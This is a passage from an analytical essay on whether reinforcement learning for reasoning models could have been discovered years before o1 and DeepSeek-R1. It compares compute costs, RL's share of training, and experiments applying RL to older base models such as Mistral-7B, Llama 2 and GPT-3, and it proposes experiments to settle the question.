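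Ord's estimate, even if correct, does not imply that the first reasoning models were expensive. Ord writes that OpenAI and its competitors got the early gains "effectively" for free, because RL started from such a small base. The cost rises sharply later, because once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

### The cost of longer answers

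Ord's analysis also includes the cost of running the model, which training budgets leave out. When Anthropic turned Claude into a reasoning model, most of the improvement came from letting it write about 30 times as much before answering. Customers or the company pay for those tokens with every question.

The cost of generating long answers would have been a real obstacle for GPT-3. An answer of 8,000 tokens takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which would cost about 38 cents at 2% utilisation and the V100 price implied by GPT-3's pretraining cost. An answer a thirtieth as long would cost a little over 1 cent. A company might have hesitated to offer the public a model that cost 38 cents per answer.

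But 38 cents is not too much for a research demonstration, or for a customer with a valuable problem. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. For example, one OpenAI model used 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and a later model used 5 million in December. The later model's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold. The expense of long answers could have delayed a product by a year or two, but it's a poor explanation for why nobody published the result.

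### RL's share of training since R1

In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described labs' RL spending as generally small compared with pretraining. That soon changed, at least at some companies.

| Model | RL compared with pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, January 2025 | 3.8% of GPU-hours, under 1% of FLOP | DeepSeek's published hours; FLOP calculated |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | about equal | a chart at xAI's launch event |
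| DeepSeek-V3.2, 2025 | over 10% of the cost, including other post-training | DeepSeek's own figure |
| Composer 1.5, 2026 | more than pretraining | a second-hand report |

xAI's chart for Grok 4 shows pretraining and RL as bars of about the same size. Ord, who reproduces it, thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had probably not reached that point but were not far off.

DeepSeek's figure covers post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, including fine-tuning. If the company measured it against V3's original 2.664 million GPU-hours, post-training took at least 266,000 GPU-hours and cost over $530,000 at the old price. That is nearly twice what R1 cost, but any laboratory that could pretrain a large model in 2021 could have afforded it.

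The figure for Composer 1.5, a programming model from Cursor, is the weakest. It comes from a marketing article, Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), which reports that Cursor increased RL twentyfold on the same base model. A high share can also mean that the base model was cheap, as it did for the Cantonese models, so the percentage alone doesn't show that spending was large.

Anthropic has not disclosed a breakdown of its training compute, but in December 2026 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, many of them much less. He later clarified that this includes RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). Vladimir Nesov replied there that the largest models could still have used more.

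The limit is loose, but it indicates the scale of the cost. If RL accounted for half of 10²⁶ FLOP, it would use about 4,000 to 5,000 times as much compute as R1-Zero's RL did, and would cost around $2 billion on A100s at 5% utilisation. Even a 1% share would cost $41 million. No laboratory could have paid $2 billion in 2021, and $41 million would have been a very large bet.

McCandlish's colleague Jared Kaplan thinks the size of a single run has become a poor guide to what a model can do. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan expects a company could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any one run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL use so much of it. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, the sets of tasks and automatic graders that a model practises on.

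This is good evidence for the part of the cost view that concerns research. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Nathan Lambert (2026) argues that complete post-training at the frontier is quickly moving out of reach for groups outside the large companies, much as pretraining had by early 2023.

### Whether the first gains were out of reach in 2021

The later models cost so much partly because developers had already made the cheap improvements, so a large bill in 2026 doesn't show that the first gains were expensive. For example, SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o.

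Recent figures support this for o1 and o3. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage, so models with the same base should have nearly the same loss. The table lists OpenAI's losses beside Anthropic's scores on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. 机器之心 gives both sets of numbers.

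| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The step from GPT-4o to o1 raised the score by 15.5 points. Ten times as much RL then added only 6.5 more. GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model with a much larger pretraining run, scored 10 points above GPT-4o. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, also by Ord, describes that run as a further tenfold increase over GPT-4. So the first round of reasoning RL raised the score more than a tenfold increase in pretraining did, and almost certainly cost far less.

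Claude models show a smaller jump. Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 all have a loss of 0.279, and they score 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Sonnet 3.7 was Anthropic's first reasoning model. Part of each gain may come from other changes in post-training, and the scores also reflect the longer answers that reasoning models write.

The cost of discovery is harder to dismiss, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what o1 cost to develop. You notes that even the more open developers have published nothing about research costs, and that OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023. If OpenAI spent 5% of its 2024 research compute, excluding final runs, on reasoning, that would be about $225 million, more than twice the budget assumed here for 2021.

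However, a company with billions to spend will run experiments that a poorer one would skip. OpenAI's spending on its search is therefore an upper limit on what the search required, and possibly a very high one. DeepSeek's R1-Zero recipe was simple, which helps somewhat in judging how much was needed. But DeepSeek knew from o1 that large gains were possible, so it could continue after disappointing results with more confidence than anyone could have had in 2021.

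Cost is more convincing as an explanation of what labs prioritized than as a hard limit on what they could do. A search costing $34 million, the estimate for GPT-3 at OpenAI's ratio, would have cost over 40% as much as GPT-4's final run at rental prices. In 2021, larger pretraining runs had a long record of producing better models, while reasoning RL had no such record. The choice is much easier today. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, and the same search would take less than 0.1% of that.

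## What happens when models from before 2024 get reasoning RL

Researchers could have discovered reasoning RL in 2021 only if the base models of the time could learn from it. They can partly test this today because the weights of several models from 2021 to 2023 are public. In experiments so far, RL has made such models much better at primary-school arithmetic. None has clearly learned long, self-correcting reasoning, but most of the tests used small models and short problems.

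### Mistral-7B

Mistral released Mistral-7B in September 2023. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran nearly the same GRPO recipe on it and nine other base models, without fine-tuning them first. Each model trained on about 8,000 problems with eight rollouts per problem, and only a correct final answer earned a reward. The table compares Mistral-7B with three newer models of similar size. MATH500 is a sample of 500 problems from the MATH collection, and the AIME scores average 32 attempts at each problem.

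| Base model | Released | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Checking its own work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | September 2023 | 21.2% to 75.0% | 4.2% to 15.8% | 0.0% to 0.2% | rare, no growth |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | February 2024 | 28.4% to 78.5% | 19.4% to 39.6% | 0.0% to 0.6% | rose three- to fourfold |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 39.7% to 79.2% | 13.6% to 23.0% | 0.2% to 0.2% | rose three- to fourfold |
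| Qwen2.5 7B | September 2024 | 88.2% to 91.7% | 64.6% to 78.2% | 0.3% to 15.6% | common from the start |

Mistral-7B's score on primary-school problems more than tripled after RL. Some of this gain probably came from learning to answer questions at all, since the prompt contained no worked examples. The model improved much less on competition problems, and its MATH500 score after RL was still lower than DeepSeek-Math's before RL. Its AIME score of 0.2% amounts to about two correct answers in 960 attempts.

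Mistral-7B's answers also grew longer, but many ran to the length limit with incoherent text in a mixture of languages. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to search each model's answers for signs of checking a result, going back after an error, setting sub-goals or working through cases. All of these stayed rare in Mistral-7B, so the longer answers did not reflect more reasoning.

The Mistral-7B run worked only because it used easy problems, from GSM8K and the lowest of MATH's five difficulty levels. The model did worse when the training set included harder problems, and its training collapsed on levels 3 to 5, where it seldom earned a reward and its answers grew longer without becoming more accurate. Qwen2.5 7B, by contrast, learned most from the hardest set.

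Model size does not explain why Mistral-7B failed to learn to check its work. DeepSeek-Math is the same size and came out only five months later, but its answers grew from about 300 tokens to over 1,200, and checking became much more common. Because DeepSeek had specialised the model in mathematics, this result fits the view that the content of the training text matters more than compute, although the two models differ in other ways too.

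### Direct RL on harder problems

*Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, November 2025) reports much worse results from the same model. The paper is mainly about shortening reasoning, but it also compares direct RL with supervised fine-tuning on two older base models.

| Base model | MATH500, direct RL | MATH500, fine-tuning | Average of five tests, direct RL | Average of five tests, fine-tuning |
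|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7.6% | 19.0% | 8.8% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.6% | 29.8% | 9.4% | 14.3% |

The averages make direct RL look better than it was. One of the five tests, GPQA Diamond, is multiple choice with four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Mistral-7B scored 27.8% on that test, which accounts for 5.6 points of its 8.8-point average.

The study suggests that the base models had trouble following the required answer format. Its prompt asked for the final answer in a box, and in the *SimpleRL-Zoo* experiments, penalizing answers that broke that format made training on Llama 3.1 8B collapse. The problems were also harder, from a collection designed to be challenging. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, was a tenth of Qwen's for Mistral-7B and a fifth of Qwen's for Llama.

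The comparison also gives fine-tuning an advantage it would not have had in 2021, because the worked solutions in that collection came from DeepSeek-R1. But format can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B first and then ran RL, its average went from 11.1% to 11.0%.

RL did little for a weak model on problems it could seldom solve, as in Kazakov and Javat's experiments. A laboratory that tried RL in 2021 on impressive problems rather than easy ones would probably have seen it fail.

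### RL on older models before R1

Researchers began training language models on problems with checkable answers well before o1. Many used expert iteration, a simple form of RL. The model answers each problem many times, a program keeps the correct answers, and the developers fine-tune the model on them and repeat the process. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) did this at DeepMind with a 70-billion-parameter base model in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*.

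Two studies from early 2024 used PPO, an RL algorithm that predates GRPO and relies on a learned estimate of how well an answer is going. In *ReFT*, Luong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied it to Code Llama, Meta's programming model, and Galactica, a scientific model. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) applied both methods to Llama 2, and the table gives their PPO results.

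| Base model | Released | Preparation | GSM8K without RL | GSM8K with RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's 70B model | 2022 | five worked examples in the prompt | 45.7% | 63.6% |
| Galactica 6.7B | 2022 | fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's solutions | 42.7% | 48.1% |
| Code Llama 7B | 2023 | fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's solutions | 43.6% | 53.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | two worked examples in the prompt | 5% | 32% |
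| Llama 2 13B | 2023 | two worked examples in the prompt | 3% | 41% |

RL helped every model in the table. The Llama 2 figures are the least certain, because the paper describes its starting models as pretrained in some places and as instruction-tuned in another.

The base model mattered a great deal here too. An earlier study used expert iteration on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and reached 10.7% on GSM8K. DeepMind's model reached 63.6% with the same method, or about 76% when the most common of 96 answers was used. If DeepMind followed the Chinchilla rule, pretraining its model took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a little under twice GPT-3's compute.

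Some of these runs were surprisingly large. DeepMind generated 96 answers to each of 7,118 problems per round, for up to five rounds, or as many as 3.4 million rollouts. Luong and colleagues made 300 passes over about 7,500 problems, or roughly 2.2 million rollouts at one per problem and pass. By comparison, R1-Zero had 5.3 million. A lack of rollouts therefore can't fully explain why nobody saw long reasoning emerge in 2022 or 2023.

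The tasks are a better explanation. A GSM8K problem takes only a few steps, so a model gains little by writing thousands of tokens about it, and the *ReFT* experiments also capped answers at 1,024 tokens. These runs could show that RL raises scores on easy problems, but self-correcting reasoning had almost no chance to develop in them.

Havrilla and colleagues looked for signs that RL was teaching their models something new and found few. Llama 2 reached its best GSM8K scores after only about 30,000 rollouts. With 96 attempts per problem, the 13-billion-parameter model solved 83% of the problems after RL, almost the same as the 84% it solved after ordinary fine-tuning. They concluded that the models were mostly drawing on what they had learned in pretraining, and said that better exploration was fundamental to further progress.

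Rewarding only the final answer also left mistakes in the reasoning. Uesato and colleagues paid people to read the solutions. Of the solutions with a correct final answer, 19.8% had at least one faulty step after expert iteration from the prompted model, compared with 11.4% after fine-tuning on human solutions. The estimates are noisy, but they gave any laboratory that saw them in 2022 some reason to doubt that rewarding answers alone would produce good reasoning.

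The usual order of training stages may also have hidden the effect. Before R1, developers normally fine-tuned a model on short worked answers and then ran RL. *SimpleRL-Zoo* compared RL with and without prior fine-tuning on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model from January 2025. RL without fine-tuning first raised the model's average score on six mathematics tests to 49.6%. The share of its answers with checking or backtracking rose from almost none to about half. When the model first had 2,000 steps of general fine-tuning, its average after the same RL was only 33.5%. In a separate test, 500 steps of fine-tuning on short mathematical solutions made checking less common late in RL.

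### GPT-3, PaLM, Llama 2 and GPT-4

No published run applies R1-Zero's recipe to any of the four large models whose budgets are used in the cost argument, so their pass rates are used here as a guide to how they might respond. The GPT-3 and Minerva scores in the next table come from the 2022 DeepMind paper and the Llama 2 study. Minerva is a version of PaLM that Google trained further on mathematical text. Pre-algebra is one of the easier subjects in MATH.

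| Model | Released | Primary-school problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH) | Longest text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | about 19%; 31% after fine-tuning | 7.7% on pre-algebra | 2,048 tokens |
| PaLM and Minerva | 2022 | PaLM 56.5%; Minerva 78.5% by majority vote | Minerva 71% on pre-algebra | 2,048 tokens (PaLM) |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 56.8% | about 13.6% | 4,096 tokens |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 92.0% | 84% with a Python interpreter | 8,192 or 32,768 tokens |

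Published scores overstate how often a model would earn rewards in RL, because they usually come from the model's most likely answer or a majority vote among many answers, while RL uses randomly sampled answers. DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model scored 45.7% with its most likely answers and about 59% by majority vote, but 22.3% with a single random sample.

**GPT-3** would still have earned enough rewards on easy problems. If random sampling halved its 19% accuracy, as it did for DeepMind's model, about 80% of groups of 16 rollouts would contain a correct answer. On pre-algebra, about half of the groups would contain one. Both figures are somewhat too high because they treat all problems as equally hard. GPT-3 would have earned almost no rewards on AIME problems. Mistral-7B, which had a similarly low score on MATH, got much better at arithmetic but did not learn to check its work, and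 the same outcome seems likely for GPT-3. This is uncertain because GPT-3 is 25 times larger, and larger models explored a wider range of solutions in the Llama 2 experiments.

PaLM produced plenty of correct answers to learn from on GSM8K, and Minerva did so on easier competition problems as well as GSM8K. Minerva is the earliest good candidate for learning to check its work. Like DeepSeek-Math, it had extra training on mathematics. DeepSeek-Math's answers after RL averaged a little over 1,200 tokens, which would fit within PaLM's token limit, though reasoning as long as R1-Zero's would not.

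**Llama 2 70B** scores about the same on MATH as Llama 3.1 8B did on MATH500 before RL, and higher on GSM8K, although Llama 2 had the advantage of worked examples in its prompts. Llama 3.1 8B learned to check its answers more often when it trained on easy problems. The comparison suggests that Llama 2 70B would have earned rewards often enough to learn from GSM8K and the lower levels of MATH.

**GPT-4** would have earned frequent rewards on both kinds of problem and could have written fairly long answers. It scored 84% on MATH when prompted to write Python code and check its solutions, so it could already check its work in 2023 without reasoning RL. A score for GPT-4's base model is missing because OpenAI published results for models it had trained further.

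### The earliest plausible dates

Whether RL would have worked depends on what level of success is required. The dates below are judgments based on these experiments and on when suitable base models existed. They assume a lab already knew the recipe and could pay for the run.

| Result | Best guess | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Better scores on easy problems | 2021 | late 2020 to 2022 |
| Long reasoning with self-correction | early 2023 | mid-2022 to early 2024 |
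| Results as good as o1's | late 2023 | spring 2023 to September 2024 |

The date for easy problems is the most certain. DeepMind had the result by November 2022, with a base model that took less than twice GPT-3's compute. GPT-3's pass rate suggests that OpenAI could have had it sooner. But a laboratory in 2020 would have had to come up with both the prompt and the problems, because GPT-3 reaches 19% only when its prompt asks for step-by-step solutions, a technique that researchers popularised in 2022, and GSM8K dates from late 2021.

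Self-correcting reasoning is harder to date because it can be short or long. With reasoning RL, Minerva might have learned brief checks in mid-2022. Reasoning over many thousands of tokens also needed a longer context, so GPT-4, released in March 2023, is a more likely starting point. The late end of the range is February 2024, when DeepSeek-Math was released, because this 7-billion-parameter model demonstrably could learn to check itself.

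Other evidence supports a later date. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) ran RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is newer than any of these models. Accuracy rose, but words such as "recheck" and "retry" became no more frequent, and the paper concludes that reinforcing self-checking requires a strong base model. However, counting words is a poor test of self-checking, because *SimpleRL-Zoo* examined DeepSeek-Math's answers and found many checks that used none of the expected words.

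A base model that responds to RL is far from enough for an o1-level result, which means solving most AIME problems. Even Qwen2.5 32B, with 11 times GPT-3's pretraining compute, reached only 27.2% on AIME 2024 in the *SimpleRL-Zoo* runs, although a larger and harder set of problems might have raised its score. The largest laboratories could probably have trained a base model as good as DeepSeek-V3 by early 2023. Extending its context, collecting problems and running RL would have taken at least several more months. An o1-level result became possible no later than o1's release.

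### An experiment that would decide it

The most informative test would be a full R1-Zero run on Llama 2 70B. Its weights are public, and Meta stopped collecting its pretraining text in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared. The model therefore can't have learned to reason from chatbot answers posted online, as Mistral-7B might have. By the earlier estimates, the run would cost $0.5 million to $2.4 million at 2023 prices.

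The details would matter as much as the number of rollouts:

- The researchers would first extend the model's context to at least 16,000 tokens, using only old text.
- Training would start with GSM8K and move to harder problems as the pass rate rose, with no fine-tuning beforehand and no penalty for the answer format.
- They would repeat the run with several random seeds, since chance alone can decide whether RL on a weak model succeeds.
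- People or a capable model would judge whether each answer contained a real check, and AIME 2024 would serve as the final test because it took place after the text cutoff.

If reasoning RL taught Llama 2 to correct itself over thousands of tokens, then a good enough base model existed by mid-2023, and something else must explain the delay after that date. If RL improved only its arithmetic, the base model was the obstacle, but the experiment would not show whether the model needed more pretraining compute or different pretraining text.

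Separating those two would require new base models. Researchers could pretrain three with GPT-3's compute and then give them identical RL training: one on ordinary web text from before 2021, one on text from the same years selected for mathematics with rule-based filters, and one on modern text. *Echo Chamber* (2025) used a small version of this design, with models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters and known mixtures of mathematical text. RL usually pushed the smaller models towards a single style of solution from their pretraining data, while a larger model trained on the same text reached higher accuracy.

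*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) shows that a strict date limit on training data is practical. It describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. The model's download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, also offers a twin with the same design and training compute but trained on modern text. The pair can't settle what reasoning RL would do for models from before 2024, because pretraining took only about 6% of GPT-3's compute by the standard estimate, and the old-text model's RL used an AI judge rather than checkable answers.

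A cutoff before 2021 would also exclude text written by modern language models, but such text is probably not essential. Microsoft AI (2026) pretrained its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 without synthetic text and tried to remove AI-written pages from the data it collected. But Microsoft used 30 trillion tokens, a hundred times as many as GPT-3 was trained on, including recent human writing.

If the model trained on filtered old text learned to reason and the one trained on ordinary old text did not, developers in 2020 lacked only the knowledge of what to train on. If both failed and the model trained on modern text succeeded, newer text contains something important that filtering old text could not have supplied. If all three failed, GPT-3's compute was probably too little, regardless of the text.
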